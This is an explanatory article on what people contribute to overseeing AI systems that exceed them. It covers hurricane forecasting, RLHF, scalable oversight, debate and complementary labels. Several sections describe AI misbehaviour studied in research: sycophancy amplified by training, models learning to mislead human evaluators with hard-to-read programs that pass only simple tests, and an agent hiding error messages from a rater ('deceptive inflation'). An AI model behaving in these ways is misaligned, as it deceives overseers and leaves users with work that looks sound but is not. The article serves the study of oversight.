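# What humans contribute to oversight of AI systems that exceed them at the task

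## The argument that oversight needs a competent judge

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means people monitoring, correcting, approving or stopping an AI system, during training or after deployment. People now oversee some systems that do the task better than they do, and there are two broad views of what people contribute in such cases. On the judging view, oversight works only as far as people can tell good outputs from bad ones. On the wider view, people also contribute facts the system lacks, a sense of what others want and will accept, a way to handle cases unlike any in its training, and the authority to decide.

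Hurricane forecasting is an unusually well-measured case. Every six hours during a storm, forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) publish an official forecast of its path and strength. They draw on a range of computer models, and in 2025 they began using AI models too, including one from Google DeepMind. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compared that season's forecasts with the paths the storms took and found that the DeepMind model had "slightly outperformed" the official Atlantic track forecasts at 12 to 72 hours ahead. The model was still outperforming the official track forecast in early September 2026, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026).

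When Hurricane Isaias formed that autumn, most physics-based models predicted a weaker storm on a different path. Conventional models at first forecast that it would head towards south-eastern Louisiana, according to KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026). KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias* reports that the forecasters favoured the DeepMind model from their first advisory and predicted a Category 2 hurricane. Isaias came ashore near Destin, Florida, as a Category 2 storm.

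The forecasters could not follow the model's reasoning. "We don't know why they might get a forecast right," says Michael Lowry, a hurricane expert quoted by KJZZ, and he says the same about forecasts they get wrong. In the article KSL carried, NHC director Michael Brennan gives other reasons for trusting the model: its record, its consistency between runs, and NHC's part in training it on accurate storm data. The forecasters could still have overruled it. Dan Brown of NHC says in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* that individual models can "wildly flip" between runs and specialists use their experience to decide which models fit a given storm.

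### The argument and the training it describes

One could conclude from this case that the forecasters' supervision has little time left. Spelled out, the reasoning runs:

1. Oversight works through people's verdicts on an AI system's outputs. A verdict is a judgement that an output is right or wrong, acceptable or not, or better than another.
2. A verdict helps only if it tracks correctness.
3. Tracking correctness takes competence close to what the task itself takes.
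4. The AI system exceeds human competence at the task.

So human oversight of that system stops helping.

Parts of this argument appear separately in the literature. Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* attributes the appeal of human involvement to an assumption that people make better decisions than AI, "which isn't always true". *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) describes the human at the end of the chain of supervision as fast becoming "the weak link".

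The premise about verdicts fits current training fairly well. A language model first learns to continue text, which does not by itself make it helpful or truthful. Developers then commonly apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two or more answers to the same request and mark which is better. The developers train a second model, the reward model, on those choices to estimate how people would rate answers nobody has read. The language model then produces many more answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A limited number of human comparisons, including any errors in them, therefore shapes a very large amount of training. Shi and colleagues write that RLHF and a related technique "depend on humans accurately judging model outputs". Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable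 Oversight Mechanisms*, attribute the limits of RLHF to the same dependence.

To check whether a verdict is accurate, researchers need a ground truth, an answer they accept as correct. For hurricanes it is the "best track", the storm history that NHC analysts settle on afterwards. This also involves human judgement, and Cangialosi and colleagues describe the best track as "subjectively smoothed". For a research plan or a piece of advice, later observations may not show whether the verdict was right, and the ground truth is then only the verdict of the best judges available.

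Developers also use AI raters, models that give verdicts in place of people. *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (2024) describes how Anthropic had a model give feedback according to principles that people had written, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. People still contribute, though less directly, by writing the principles and deciding whether the AI rater is any good.

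These human contributions can fail for reasons other than a lack of competence. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues find human judgements at every stage, from curating training data to overseeing deployed systems, and identify five bottlenecks: people's judgements are biased and depend on context, their values conflict, their attention is limited, they reason poorly about what would have happened otherwise, and they lack the expertise to verify some outputs. The four-step argument depends on the last of these, but even an expert overseer can fail for lack of time.

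### Scalable oversight

The research began with the problem of limited human time, which Amodei, Olah and colleagues named "scalable oversight" in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). Their example is a robot that cleans an office. Its designers would like to reward it according to how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Nobody has a few hours for every training example, so the designers use signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. A robot can satisfy that signal by hiding the mess.

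As a remedy, they explored showing the robot its real reward on a small fraction of occasions and letting it learn which easily obtained signals predict that reward, and under what conditions. The user is perfectly able to judge whether an office is clean, but can't do so often enough to supply the reward every time.

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) defined scalable oversight as supervising AI systems that "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task". This is the meaning that matters for the four-step argument. More hours may not help a judge supervise such systems, because the judge may lack the skill to evaluate their work.

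Later writers use "scalable oversight" for both problems. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists the cost of frequent human evaluation alongside the difficulty of evaluating complex behaviour, while *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) defines the field as oversight in which the supervisor is less capable or knowledgeable than the system. Google DeepMind researchers say "amplified oversight" instead. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) explain in *Human-AI Complementarity* that "scalable" can also mean covering a large number of inputs. The methods remain mostly experimental, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier AI laboratory using such protocols in production.

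### What it means for a system to exceed people

The 2022 definition says "most skills" and "potentially". The four-step argument has no such qualifications, and its last premise can mean quite different things.

A system can be better on average and still lose on many individual cases. *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* (Freedman, 2025) reports an analysis of DeepMind's hurricane model by James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief. The model beat all other computer guidance on track and intensity over the whole season, but its performance varied from storm to storm. Cangialosi and colleagues also found that the official forecasts predicted rapid intensification, a sudden strengthening of the winds that is hard to forecast, better than the model guidance did. When a system is better only on average, human verdicts can still improve on it if someone can tell which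 cases are the exceptions.

Being better on every case is a much stronger claim. A pocket calculator comes close to this in arithmetic, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used this gap in an experiment on school maths problems by giving a calculator to the AI model that argued for an answer but not to the model that judged. A person who overrules a working calculator on the product of two long numbers will only make things worse. But that person may still notice that somebody multiplied the wrong two numbers, because the purpose of the calculation is not one of the calculator's inputs.

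If a system is better than a person at judging answers as well as producing them, the person loses the position of judge too. Jain and colleagues compared AI and human raters at fact-checking. Their AI rater splits a sentence into factual claims, searches the web for evidence on each, and rates the sentence, taking the majority verdict over up to 50 runs. On 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models, the AI rater matched the ground truth 87.7% of the time. Human raters matched it 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote.

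The AI rater was clearly more accurate on average, but on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, it scored 60.5% and the people scored 71.3%. The human raters were online workers not selected for skill at fact-checking, so the gap with experts could be quite different. The ground truth came from other, higher-quality human raters.

In hurricane forecasting, the rough equivalent of an AI rater is an automatic blend, which combines several models and in some cases weights each by its past performance. Forecasters also combine models, using their own judgement, as part of their work. Cangialosi and colleagues found that the official Atlantic track forecasts beat the main blends in 2025, though the two were about level over 2023–25. The 2025 comparison is not quite fair, because the forecasters had the DeepMind model that year, whereas NHC added it to some of its blends only in 2026,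 as Brown told AFP in a report carried by The Straits Times.

A human's judgment of whether an answer is correct becomes useless only when the system is better than the human on every case, both at producing answers and at judging them. Of these examples, only arithmetic meets that condition.

### Denying the other premises

People may still be able to judge the work of a system that clearly exceeds them at the task, because checking an answer can take less competence than finding it. For example, someone who could never find the factors of a very large number can multiply two proposed factors and check whether the product matches.

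Bowman and colleagues looked for something similar in less tidy material. Their "sandwiching" design uses tasks on which a model does better than ordinary participants but worse than experts. The participants supervise the model without expert help, and the experts then assess how well they did. In a simplified trial that used answer keys instead of experts, participants chatted with an unreliable AI assistant to answer specialist exam questions, or questions about a story too long to read in the time allowed. They scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. The trial was small, with five people and 100 questions per task, and the researchers excluded one person on each task who had outperformed the model without help. Still, the remaining participants lacked knowledge or time that the task demanded, and their judgement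 added something to the assistant's.

Research on splitting up tasks, and on having AI systems criticise or debate answers in front of a human judge, rests on the same hope, which can prove false. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that splitting a task helps only if people can judge the parts more easily than the whole. One part might be deciding how much an experiment on one model reveals about whether another is scheming, and experts may disagree about that too. Whether the parts are easier to judge in alignment research is an open question.

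The premise that a verdict helps only if it tracks correctness is ambiguous. If it means that the verdict must be at least as accurate as the AI system, it is false, because a less accurate person who errs on different cases can still correct some of the system's mistakes. Combining human and AI judgements relies on this. Shi and colleagues found that panels of human raters were right, and the AI model wrong, on 12.7% of 3,957 safety-related items, although the panels were slightly less accurate overall. If the premise means only that verdicts must favour right answers over wrong ones to some degree, it is true, but it may then require only modest competence and no longer supports the next step of the argument.

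Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues offer a way to measure this weaker requirement. Let p(true) be the probability that a judge gives the true answer after hearing an AI system argue for it, and p(false) the probability that the judge gives the false answer after hearing the system argue for that. Their measure is log p(true) − log p(false). A judge with values of 0.8 and 0.6 scores about 0.29, so this judge is easily fooled but still rewards honesty over lying. A judge who believes whatever the system says scores zero, because both probabilities are 1. That judge provides no oversight, but will still be right most of the time if the system is truthful most of the time.

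Both replies stay within the judging view. They still rely mainly on human verdicts, and propose either improving them or using them where they are good enough.

On the wider view, judging outputs is only one way to oversee an AI system. Axios describes a demonstration of Operator, an OpenAI agent for carrying out tasks online, which handed control to the user when it needed login or payment details. The user supplied information and permission without grading any output. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that people cannot approve every action of an agent that takes many. It calls for human decisions at defined points, chosen according to how risky and reversible the action is, and for agents that can pause and ask for input. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) describes oversight as the capacity to monitor, interpret and intervene.

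A defender of the judging view can answer that approving an irreversible action is itself a judgment, and that a poor judge will approve the wrong actions. This seems right about approvals, but it applies much less when a person supplies a payment detail or a fact about the situation that the system cannot observe.

Some interventions are hard to assign to either side. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) studied novice software engineering students overseeing generative AI. Of the interventions the students declared, 74.4% were prompted by a problem of fitness for purpose, such as a mismatch with the project's scope or its stakeholders' needs, and only 16.9% by a problem of correctness. A complaint about fitness is a verdict, but it rests on knowledge of the project, which an AI system does not acquire by becoming a better programmer. The percentages are based on self-reports, and they don't show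 how often the interventions improved the software.

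## Training on human verdicts that are wrong or incomplete

RLHF trains the reward model on raters' wrong verdicts as well as their correct ones. The harm from the wrong verdicts depends less on how many there are than on whether they follow a pattern.

### From comparisons to behaviour

Developers commonly turn comparisons into scores with the Bradley-Terry formula. For a request x and two answers y and y′, the formula is

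P(a rater prefers y to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Here r is the reward model's score. Two answers with equal scores should each win half of their comparisons against each other, and an answer one point ahead should win about 73%. Developers fit the reward model by looking for the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable.

When developers train the language model on these scores, they add a penalty for moving far from its original behaviour. In the ideal result, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β measures how hard the training pushes towards reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses this formula to study the effect of rater bias. A one-point lead in score multiplies an answer's odds against a rival by about 2.7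 at β = 1 and about 20 at β = 3, so a modest difference in score can become a large difference in behaviour.

Random errors do fairly little damage in this process. Suppose raters would prefer one answer 73% of the time, but a fifth of their clicks are accidental and land on either answer equally often. They will then choose that answer about 68% of the time, and its fitted lead will shrink from 1 point to about 0.8 but not disappear. With enough comparisons, the remaining noise averages out. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that if people choose exactly as the formula describes, unlimited comparisons would determine how much they value each possible course of events, up to a constant that doesn't affect training.

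Systematic errors don't average out. If raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one 73% of the time, the reward model will score the wrong answer one point higher, and more comparisons will only make that estimate more precise.

To see how optimisation affects the errors, suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 60 are correct, 30 are visibly wrong and 10 are convincingly wrong. A rater passes 80% of the correct answers, 5% of the visibly wrong ones and 90% of the convincingly wrong ones. On average, 48 + 1.5 + 9 = 58.5 answers pass. The share of wrong answers falls from 40% to about 18%, but the share of convincingly wrong ones rises from 10% to about 15%.

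Repeatedly filtering the surviving answers with the same pass rates imitates stronger optimisation. In the formula above, the reward is then the logarithm of the pass rate, and β is the number of rounds.

| Rounds of selection | Correct | Visibly wrong | Convincingly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 1 | 82.1% | 2.6% | 15.4% |
| 2 | 82.4% | 0.2% | 17.4% |
| 5 | 76.9% | under 0.1% | 23.1% |
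| 10 | 64.9% | under 0.1% | 35.1% |
| 16 | 47.7% | under 0.1% | 52.3% |

The share of correct answers peaks after two rounds, and by round 16 most of the survivors are convincing errors. Convincing errors take over only because the rater passes them more often than correct answers. If the rater passed 70% of them instead of 90%, their share would still rise at first, to about 12%, but further rounds would gradually remove them. So a rater can let many errors through and still be useful for training, as long as the errors don't look better to it than correct answers. Actual training is more complicated, because the model can also produce new kinds of convincing error that the rater has never seen.

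Shapira and colleagues studied one such error, sycophancy, in which a model affirms a user's beliefs even when they are false. They prove that under weak optimisation, agreement with a false belief increases when agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. Under strong optimisation, the average can fail to predict the result, because a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can dominate. Training has little agreement to amplify if the original model almost never agrees with the false belief.

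To find out how often the condition holds, they took factual questions and added a user's mistaken suggestion or a challenge to the right answer. For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When they had a model write several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common on these prompts as the number of answers grew, and less common on the rest. The human preferences these reward models had learned therefore still favoured the correct answer on most prompts.

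A rater may favour an answer that agrees with the user because it seems kinder, or because the rater shares the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the request also rates the answers, as users do when they give a reply a thumbs-up. OpenAI has already had to deal with sycophancy in a released product. In April 2025, it rolled back an update to GPT-4o after the model became excessively flattering (*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?*, 2026).

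Shapira and colleagues derive a remedy that subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. The penalty requires a reliable detector of agreement, and training may exploit the detector's mistakes too. It also requires someone who knows which beliefs are false, so it can't fully replace a competent judge.

### Learning to convince the rater

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on imperfect approval makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. They trained small language models on each of two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a Python program to solve a problem. The researchers then showed people outputs from before and after training, without telling them which were which.

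Thirty-five people hired through the freelancing site Upwork judged the passages, with three minutes per item. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each and the option to run their own tests. Correct verdicts earned higher pay. After training, the models were barely more correct, but people approved their outputs more often and accepted many more of the wrong ones.

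| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after | Mistaken verdicts overall, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model built for the task | 6.0 points | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Passages, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

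In a pilot study, people checked programs by writing a few simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem. After training, wrong programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote, even when they failed most of the full set of tests. They were also harder to read, which made the evaluators more dependent on testing. The evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on those written before training and still made more mistakes. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their errors misled people far less often.

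The passage results have held up less well. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report what they consider major bugs in the code. The code cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward models received the question, the options and the argument, but not the passage. A model trained under these conditions can still learn to sound convincing, but it has almost no way to learn to answer correctly.

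Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model, supplying the missing text, switching to a newer language model and making some smaller changes. Accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%. To isolate the effect of the text, they then removed it and kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall. In their replication of the original set-up, it had fallen while the reward rose.

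Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, the other passage experiment or the training on programs. In the programming task, the code had cut off only about a third of the problem descriptions, though a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. People in the 2024 study did accept more wrong outputs after the model was trained, but the critique undermines the inference that ordinary training would mislead them as much. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that such misleading behaviour has occurred in deployed systems trained on user feedback. It remains unclear how strong the effect is in well-built training with hired raters.

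### When the rater sees only part of the work

A competent, unhurried rater can still give a wrong verdict if they can't see everything the AI did. Lang and colleagues illustrate this with an AI agent that installs software while the rater reads a log. The log normally shows an error message when an installation fails, but the agent can add a command that suppresses such messages, so the rater doesn't see an error they would have understood.

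To analyse such cases, they change what the rater compares in the Bradley-Terry formula. Let o be what the rater observes and G the value, to the rater, of everything that actually happened. Leaving aside a scaling factor,

P(the rater prefers o to o′) = σ(E[G | o] − E[G | o′]),

where each expectation uses the rater's own beliefs about what lies behind the observation. Training on these preferences improves how good the work looks to someone with those beliefs.

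Suppose the rater scores an installation that the agent never tried at 0, a failure with a visible error at −5 and a hidden failure at −6. If the log does not mention the installation, the agent may never have tried it, or may have failed and hidden the error. A rater who puts the probability of hiding at 10% scores that log at 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6, much better than the −5 for a visible error, so the agent learns to suppress errors. At 90%, the score is −5.4 and the agent does better by letting the error show. With these numbers, hiding the error scores better whenever the rater's probability is below five sixths, so even a rather suspicious rater would reward concealment.

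Lang and colleagues call this "deceptive inflation". The trained behaviour makes the rater overestimate the work more than the truly best behaviour would, and so earns a better score. Too much suspicion can also cause problems. If a successful installation leaves no trace in the log and the rater tends to assume this means nothing happened, the agent may learn to produce a long, detailed log that the rater would rather not have. They call this "overjustification", and compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting on last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

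Lang and colleagues prove that if the same events always produce the same observations, and training settles on behaviour that looks best but isn't, that behaviour must show at least one of these faults compared with any truly best behaviour that looks less good. The proof assumes that raters compare expected values according to the formula. Real people are less consistent, and Lang and colleagues expect the practical problems to be at least as bad.

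When feedback is wrong because the rater has false beliefs about what the AI did, one response is to model those beliefs. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) uses the example of an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but people thought it had grasped the ball and gave positive feedback. Ordinary training on that feedback rewards hovering in front of the ball. A system with an accurate model of the rater's beliefs could infer that the rater likes grasping, and reward that instead.

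In their model, a rater cares about certain features of what happened and assigns a value to each. The total value is the sum of these values, each weighted by how strongly the feature is present. The rater's feedback uses the same values but weights them by how strongly the rater believes each feature is present. Given enough feedback and a correct account of the rater's beliefs, one can try to infer the values.

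Suppose a rater cares about two features, whether the hand grasps the ball and whether it scratches the table. The rater gives 5 to a video in which they believe the hand grasped the ball without scratching the table, and 2 to a video in which they believe it did both. Grasping must be worth 5 and scratching −3, so the system can also infer that scratching the table without grasping the ball is worth −3, though no video looked like that to the rater. The calculation is the same whether or not the hand really grasped the ball in either video. But if the camera never shows the table and the rater always assumes it is unscratched, any value for scratching fits the feedback equally well.

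The same logic gives a general condition when each combination of features is written as a list of numbers. The feedback determines the value of every possible course of events if each true combination is a weighted sum of combinations that the rater believed to be true at some point. If nothing else is known about the rater's values, this condition is also necessary. The rater's beliefs can be false, as long as they are known and varied enough.

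This approach allows for human error, because a verdict can be wrong about the case and still provide evidence of what the rater wants. But the modeller has to know which features matter to the rater, what the rater believed and which features were present in each case. In the robot hand example, something other than the rater has to establish that the hand missed the ball. Lang and Forré suggest building approximate belief models from large AI models, which they describe as a preliminary proposal.

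There is also little evidence that modelling the rater's partial view works. Lang and colleagues tried it in four variants of their installation examples, using a simulated rater whose beliefs they knew exactly. It led to the best behaviour in three variants, though they attribute one of those results to luck. Ordinary training led to the best behaviour in none. Even a perfect model of the rater's beliefs leaves some ambiguity in the hidden-error example, because a successful installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. No amount of feedback can therefore show how the rater values the two cases separately.

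### Weak supervisors and narrow experts

Other researchers leave the labels as they are and hope that the trained model will not copy the labels' mistakes. Burns and colleagues (2023) investigated weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels becomes more accurate than the supervisor. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) suggests that this happens because the training draws out knowledge the strong model already has.

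Whether a model can become more accurate than its supervisor depends on whether the supervisor's errors are random or systematic. Suppose a supervisor labels 80% of questions correctly. If the mistakes are random, no useful rule predicts them, so a strong model that already understands the subject can fit the labels about as well as possible by answering correctly. It may be right almost every time while agreeing with the supervisor on only 80% of questions. If the mistakes all fall on questions with a tempting wrong answer, the model can match every label by learning to give that answer on those questions, and will then be right only 80% of the time. A more capable model won't necessarily do better, because it can also learn this pattern more easily.

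The method also fails if the strong model lacks the relevant knowledge, or if it trains on the labels for so long that it memorises even the random mistakes. The sycophancy results suggest that people's errors often follow a pattern, so it seems unwise to rely on a strong model not to learn them.

Yin and colleagues propose asking people only for the part of the verdict they can give reliably. A cardiologist may not know which disease a patient has but still be sure that it isn't cardiovascular. Machine-learning researchers use the term "complementary label" for a statement that a particular option is wrong. With enough of these labels, they can measure an AI system's accuracy even if nobody involved can answer the questions.

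Suppose each question has K options, each in a different expert's field. The organisers pick one of the K experts at random for each question and ask whether the answer is that expert's option. A "yes" gives an ordinary label, and a "no" gives a complementary one. If the experts answer correctly, the complementary labels fall evenly across the K − 1 wrong options, which is called the uniformity assumption.

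Let A be the AI system's accuracy and q the share of complementary labels that name the option the AI chose. When the AI is right, no complementary label can name its answer. When it is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − A, the label names its answer with probability 1/(K − 1). Therefore

q = (1 − A)/(K − 1), and so A = 1 − (K − 1)q.

With four options and q = 0.05, the estimated accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.05 = 85%.

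Complementary labels give a larger sampling error than ordinary ones. With n ordinary labels, the variance of the estimated accuracy is A(1 − A)/n. With n complementary labels, it is (K − 1)²q(1 − q)/n. In the example, these are 0.1275/n and 0.4275/n, so the standard error with 1,000 labels is about 1.1 percentage points for ordinary labels and 2.1 for complementary ones. Matching the precision of 1,000 ordinary labels would take about 3,350 complementary ones. The ratio of the two variances is 1 + (K − 2)/A, which becomes very large when there are many options and the AI is often wrong. With 16 options and an accuracy of 20%, it takes 71 complementary labels to match the precision of one ordinary label.

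In tests by Yin and colleagues on a set of medical exam questions, 300 complementary labels gave an average estimate of 92.67% over three runs, against 92.66% from the full set of ordinary labels. But on a small set of Japanese financial reports, which the AI had to sort into 16 industries, the estimate from complementary labels alone had an average standard deviation of more than 16 points within a run. Combining the two kinds of label, with more weight on the more precise kind, usually gave steadier estimates than either kind alone. The researchers generated the complementary labels from known answers instead of asking experts, so the labels had none of the errors people make.

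Those errors could distort the accuracy estimate considerably. The earlier system, with four options and 85% accuracy, might pick a tempting option whenever it is wrong. If the expert on that option often hesitates to rule it out, complementary labels might name it half as often as they should. Then q would fall to 0.025 and the estimated accuracy would rise to 92.5%, although the system is no better. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the method would need adjusting for biased or uncertain answers and for overlapping fields.

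When the assumption holds, the labels can help improve systems as well as measure them. Accuracy falls linearly as q rises, so the system with the lowest q is also the most accurate, apart from sampling error. Yin and colleagues used such scores to search automatically for better ways of organising several calls to a language model. The resulting systems beat manually designed ones on science questions, maths problems and medical abstracts, although the researchers tried two versions of the score and reported whichever did better.

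The method needs a list of options that experts can divide among themselves. Yin and colleagues suggest that debugging could supply one, since each engineer can say whether a fault lies in their own component even when nobody knows its cause. Such a list is much harder to identify for an open-ended research plan.

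## Helping people judge work they could not do

Complementary labels narrow the question until a person can answer it. Another approach keeps the full question and gives the person assistance, which is AI-produced material to read before giving a verdict. Most of these methods assume that checking work is easier than producing it.

Some work is easier to check than to do, but this depends on the claim being checked. Finding the factors of 8,051 by trying each prime number in turn takes 23 divisions, while checking that they are 83 and 97 takes one multiplication. If someone says that 8,053 is prime, there are no factors to multiply, and a person checking by the same method has to do all 24 divisions. Checking that a program has no security holes is more like checking that a number is prime.

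A long plan with delayed effects is even harder to judge. Suppose an AI system proposes how a city should get its water for the next thirty years. A person can check the arithmetic and confirm that the reservoirs exist. But the plan's quality depends on future rainfall, population and politics, so the checker has to wait thirty years or forecast them, and forecasting them was most of the work of writing the plan.

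Checking work can be harder than producing it. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which language models often failed to refute subtly wrong solutions to programming problems that they could solve from scratch. Mathematicians write proofs so that others can check them, but when OpenAI ran an internal model on ten research-level problems, the company warned that correctness "is hard to establish without expert review" (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026).

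### Choosing between experts

People who can't check a piece of work may still be able to judge whoever produced it. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence: the arguments the experts give, including their replies to each other; agreement from other experts; appraisals of their expertise, such as credentials; their interests and biases; and their track records.

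All five, especially agreement, become less straightforward when the experts are copies of one AI model, or different models trained on much the same text. Goldman pointed out that extra believers add no evidence if they would have agreed whether or not the claim was true, like the followers of a guru. A second expert's agreement is evidence only to the extent that the expert is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong.

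Suppose two experts each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and both answer "yes" to a question on which the novice has no prior opinion. If their errors are independent, the second expert is four times as likely to agree with a correct answer as with a wrong one (0.8 against 0.2), and the novice should be about 94% confident. If the second expert is a copy of the first and always gives the same answer, the novice should stay at 80%. If the experts are two similar models, the second might agree with 90% of the first one's correct answers and 60% of its wrong ones. The second model is still 80% accurate, but its agreement should raise the novice's confidence only to about 86%.

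In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) asked models to compare pairs of answers that the same model had given. On difficult questions where both answers were wrong, Qwen2.5 14B found the right answer 1.1% of the time and Gemma2 9B 13.6%. When both answers were right, Qwen kept to the right answer 98.4% of the time. These models are small by current standards, but the results show that a model's endorsement of its own consensus may be weak evidence that an answer is right.

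Judging experts by their arguments works a little better. Goldman thought that a novice who couldn't follow the specialist evidence might still notice that one expert kept leaving objections unanswered. He also recognised that quick, smooth replies may only show skill at debating. Training on human approval can reward that skill directly, so such replies are weaker evidence of knowledge in an AI system than they might be in a person.

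Appraisal works if the appraisers have some independent access to the truth. A team can get this access by testing a model on questions with known answers. A second copy of the model, asked to vouch for the first, lacks it. Copies also share whatever biases their training gave them, so looking for a copy without a conflict of interest won't help. Developers can, however, give two copies opposing interests by rewarding each for exposing the other's mistakes.

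Track records probably carry over best to judging AI systems. People who can't predict an eclipse can still check whether a predicted one happens. Identical copies of a model share a record, so developers can test one copy on thousands of questions before anyone relies on the rest. The hurricane forecasters had this kind of evidence about the DeepMind model. But a record on questions with known answers may not predict performance on harder ones, and it gives only the rate of error, so the novice still has to find out which answers are wrong.

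### Debate, critique and critiques of critiques

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, a method of oversight that uses opposing interests. Two copies of a model argue for opposite answers, and a person picks the winner.

1. Someone poses a question with two candidate answers. They must have asked what they really want to know, and one of the answers must be right.
2. Each copy argues for its answer and attacks the other's. Only the winner earns a reward.
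3. The copies narrow their dispute to a point small enough for the judge to examine. The judge must settle that point correctly.
4. The judge decides what it implies for the original question. The judge must see how much depends on it, and resist the better style.

Suppose two debaters disagree about whether a trial shows that a drug works. One says it does. The other replies that the control group contained far more smokers and cites the row of the table that shows it. A judge who couldn't have reviewed the trial can read that row. The judge still has to work out whether the difference could explain the result, but the debaters can argue about that too.

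In critique, a model lists the flaws in an answer instead of arguing against an opponent, and a person checks whether each flaw is real and whether it is serious. When the model finds no flaws, the person also has to decide whether the answer is sound or the model missed something. The person can reject everything presented, rather than choosing between two options as in a debate.

If a critique is too hard to check, another critic can criticise it. Wen and colleagues tested whether judging gets easier at each level, first with people only. They recruited 32 graduates, most of them full-time data annotators, and used 64 multiple-choice questions for each of five tasks. At the first level, people answered the questions. At the second, others read two of these answers with their reasoning, wrote a critique and gave their own answer. At the third, participants also read two critiques. On school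 maths, accuracy rose from 66.3% at the first level to 82.5% at the second and 90.6% at the third. It reached 93.8% with a fourth level.

Later judges had more work to draw on, so the fair comparison is with a vote among people who put in the same total effort. On the maths questions, a vote among critiques scored 86.6% and the critique of critiques scored 90.6%. The two methods tied at 84.4% on Chinese reading and differed by about one point or less on two other tasks. One question is worth about 1.6 points, so the gain over voting was very small on most tasks.

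In a further experiment, the same people judged AI outputs on questions that most of them found too hard. Alone, they answered 43.8% of the maths questions correctly, and the larger AI model answered 63.3%. After reading two of the AI's answers to each question, people reached 68.8%. Adding AI critiques raised this to 70.3%, but adding critiques of those critiques lowered it to 65.6%. People therefore improved on the model's results even though the model was better at the task, and most of the benefit came from reading the answers. A person reading the critiques must still judge which critic has understood the problem, and fluent critics may share an error that none of them mentions.

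### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Debate assumes that if an argument is wrong, an opponent of equal ability can find the error and show it to the judge. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano described a way this can fail, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem. A debater can present a long argument that contains an error, but neither debater knows where it is.

Suppose a debater makes the earlier claim that an enormous number has no factors in a certain vast range, when in fact it has exactly one. Asked to justify this, the debater splits the range into ten parts and claims that none of them contains a factor. One of these ten claims is false, but the opponent has to guess which. The debater then splits the part the opponent chose into ten smaller ones, and so on. After five rounds, the opponent has a one in 100,000 chance of having guessed correctly each time. The judge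 will almost certainly find no factor in the last small range and, despite having examined it correctly, rule for the wrong side.

If the judge rejects a long argument whenever the opponent insists that it is wrong somewhere, a dishonest opponent can defeat every sound long argument by saying the same thing. To rule correctly, the judge has to tell an argument with a hidden flaw from one without, which debate was supposed to make unnecessary.

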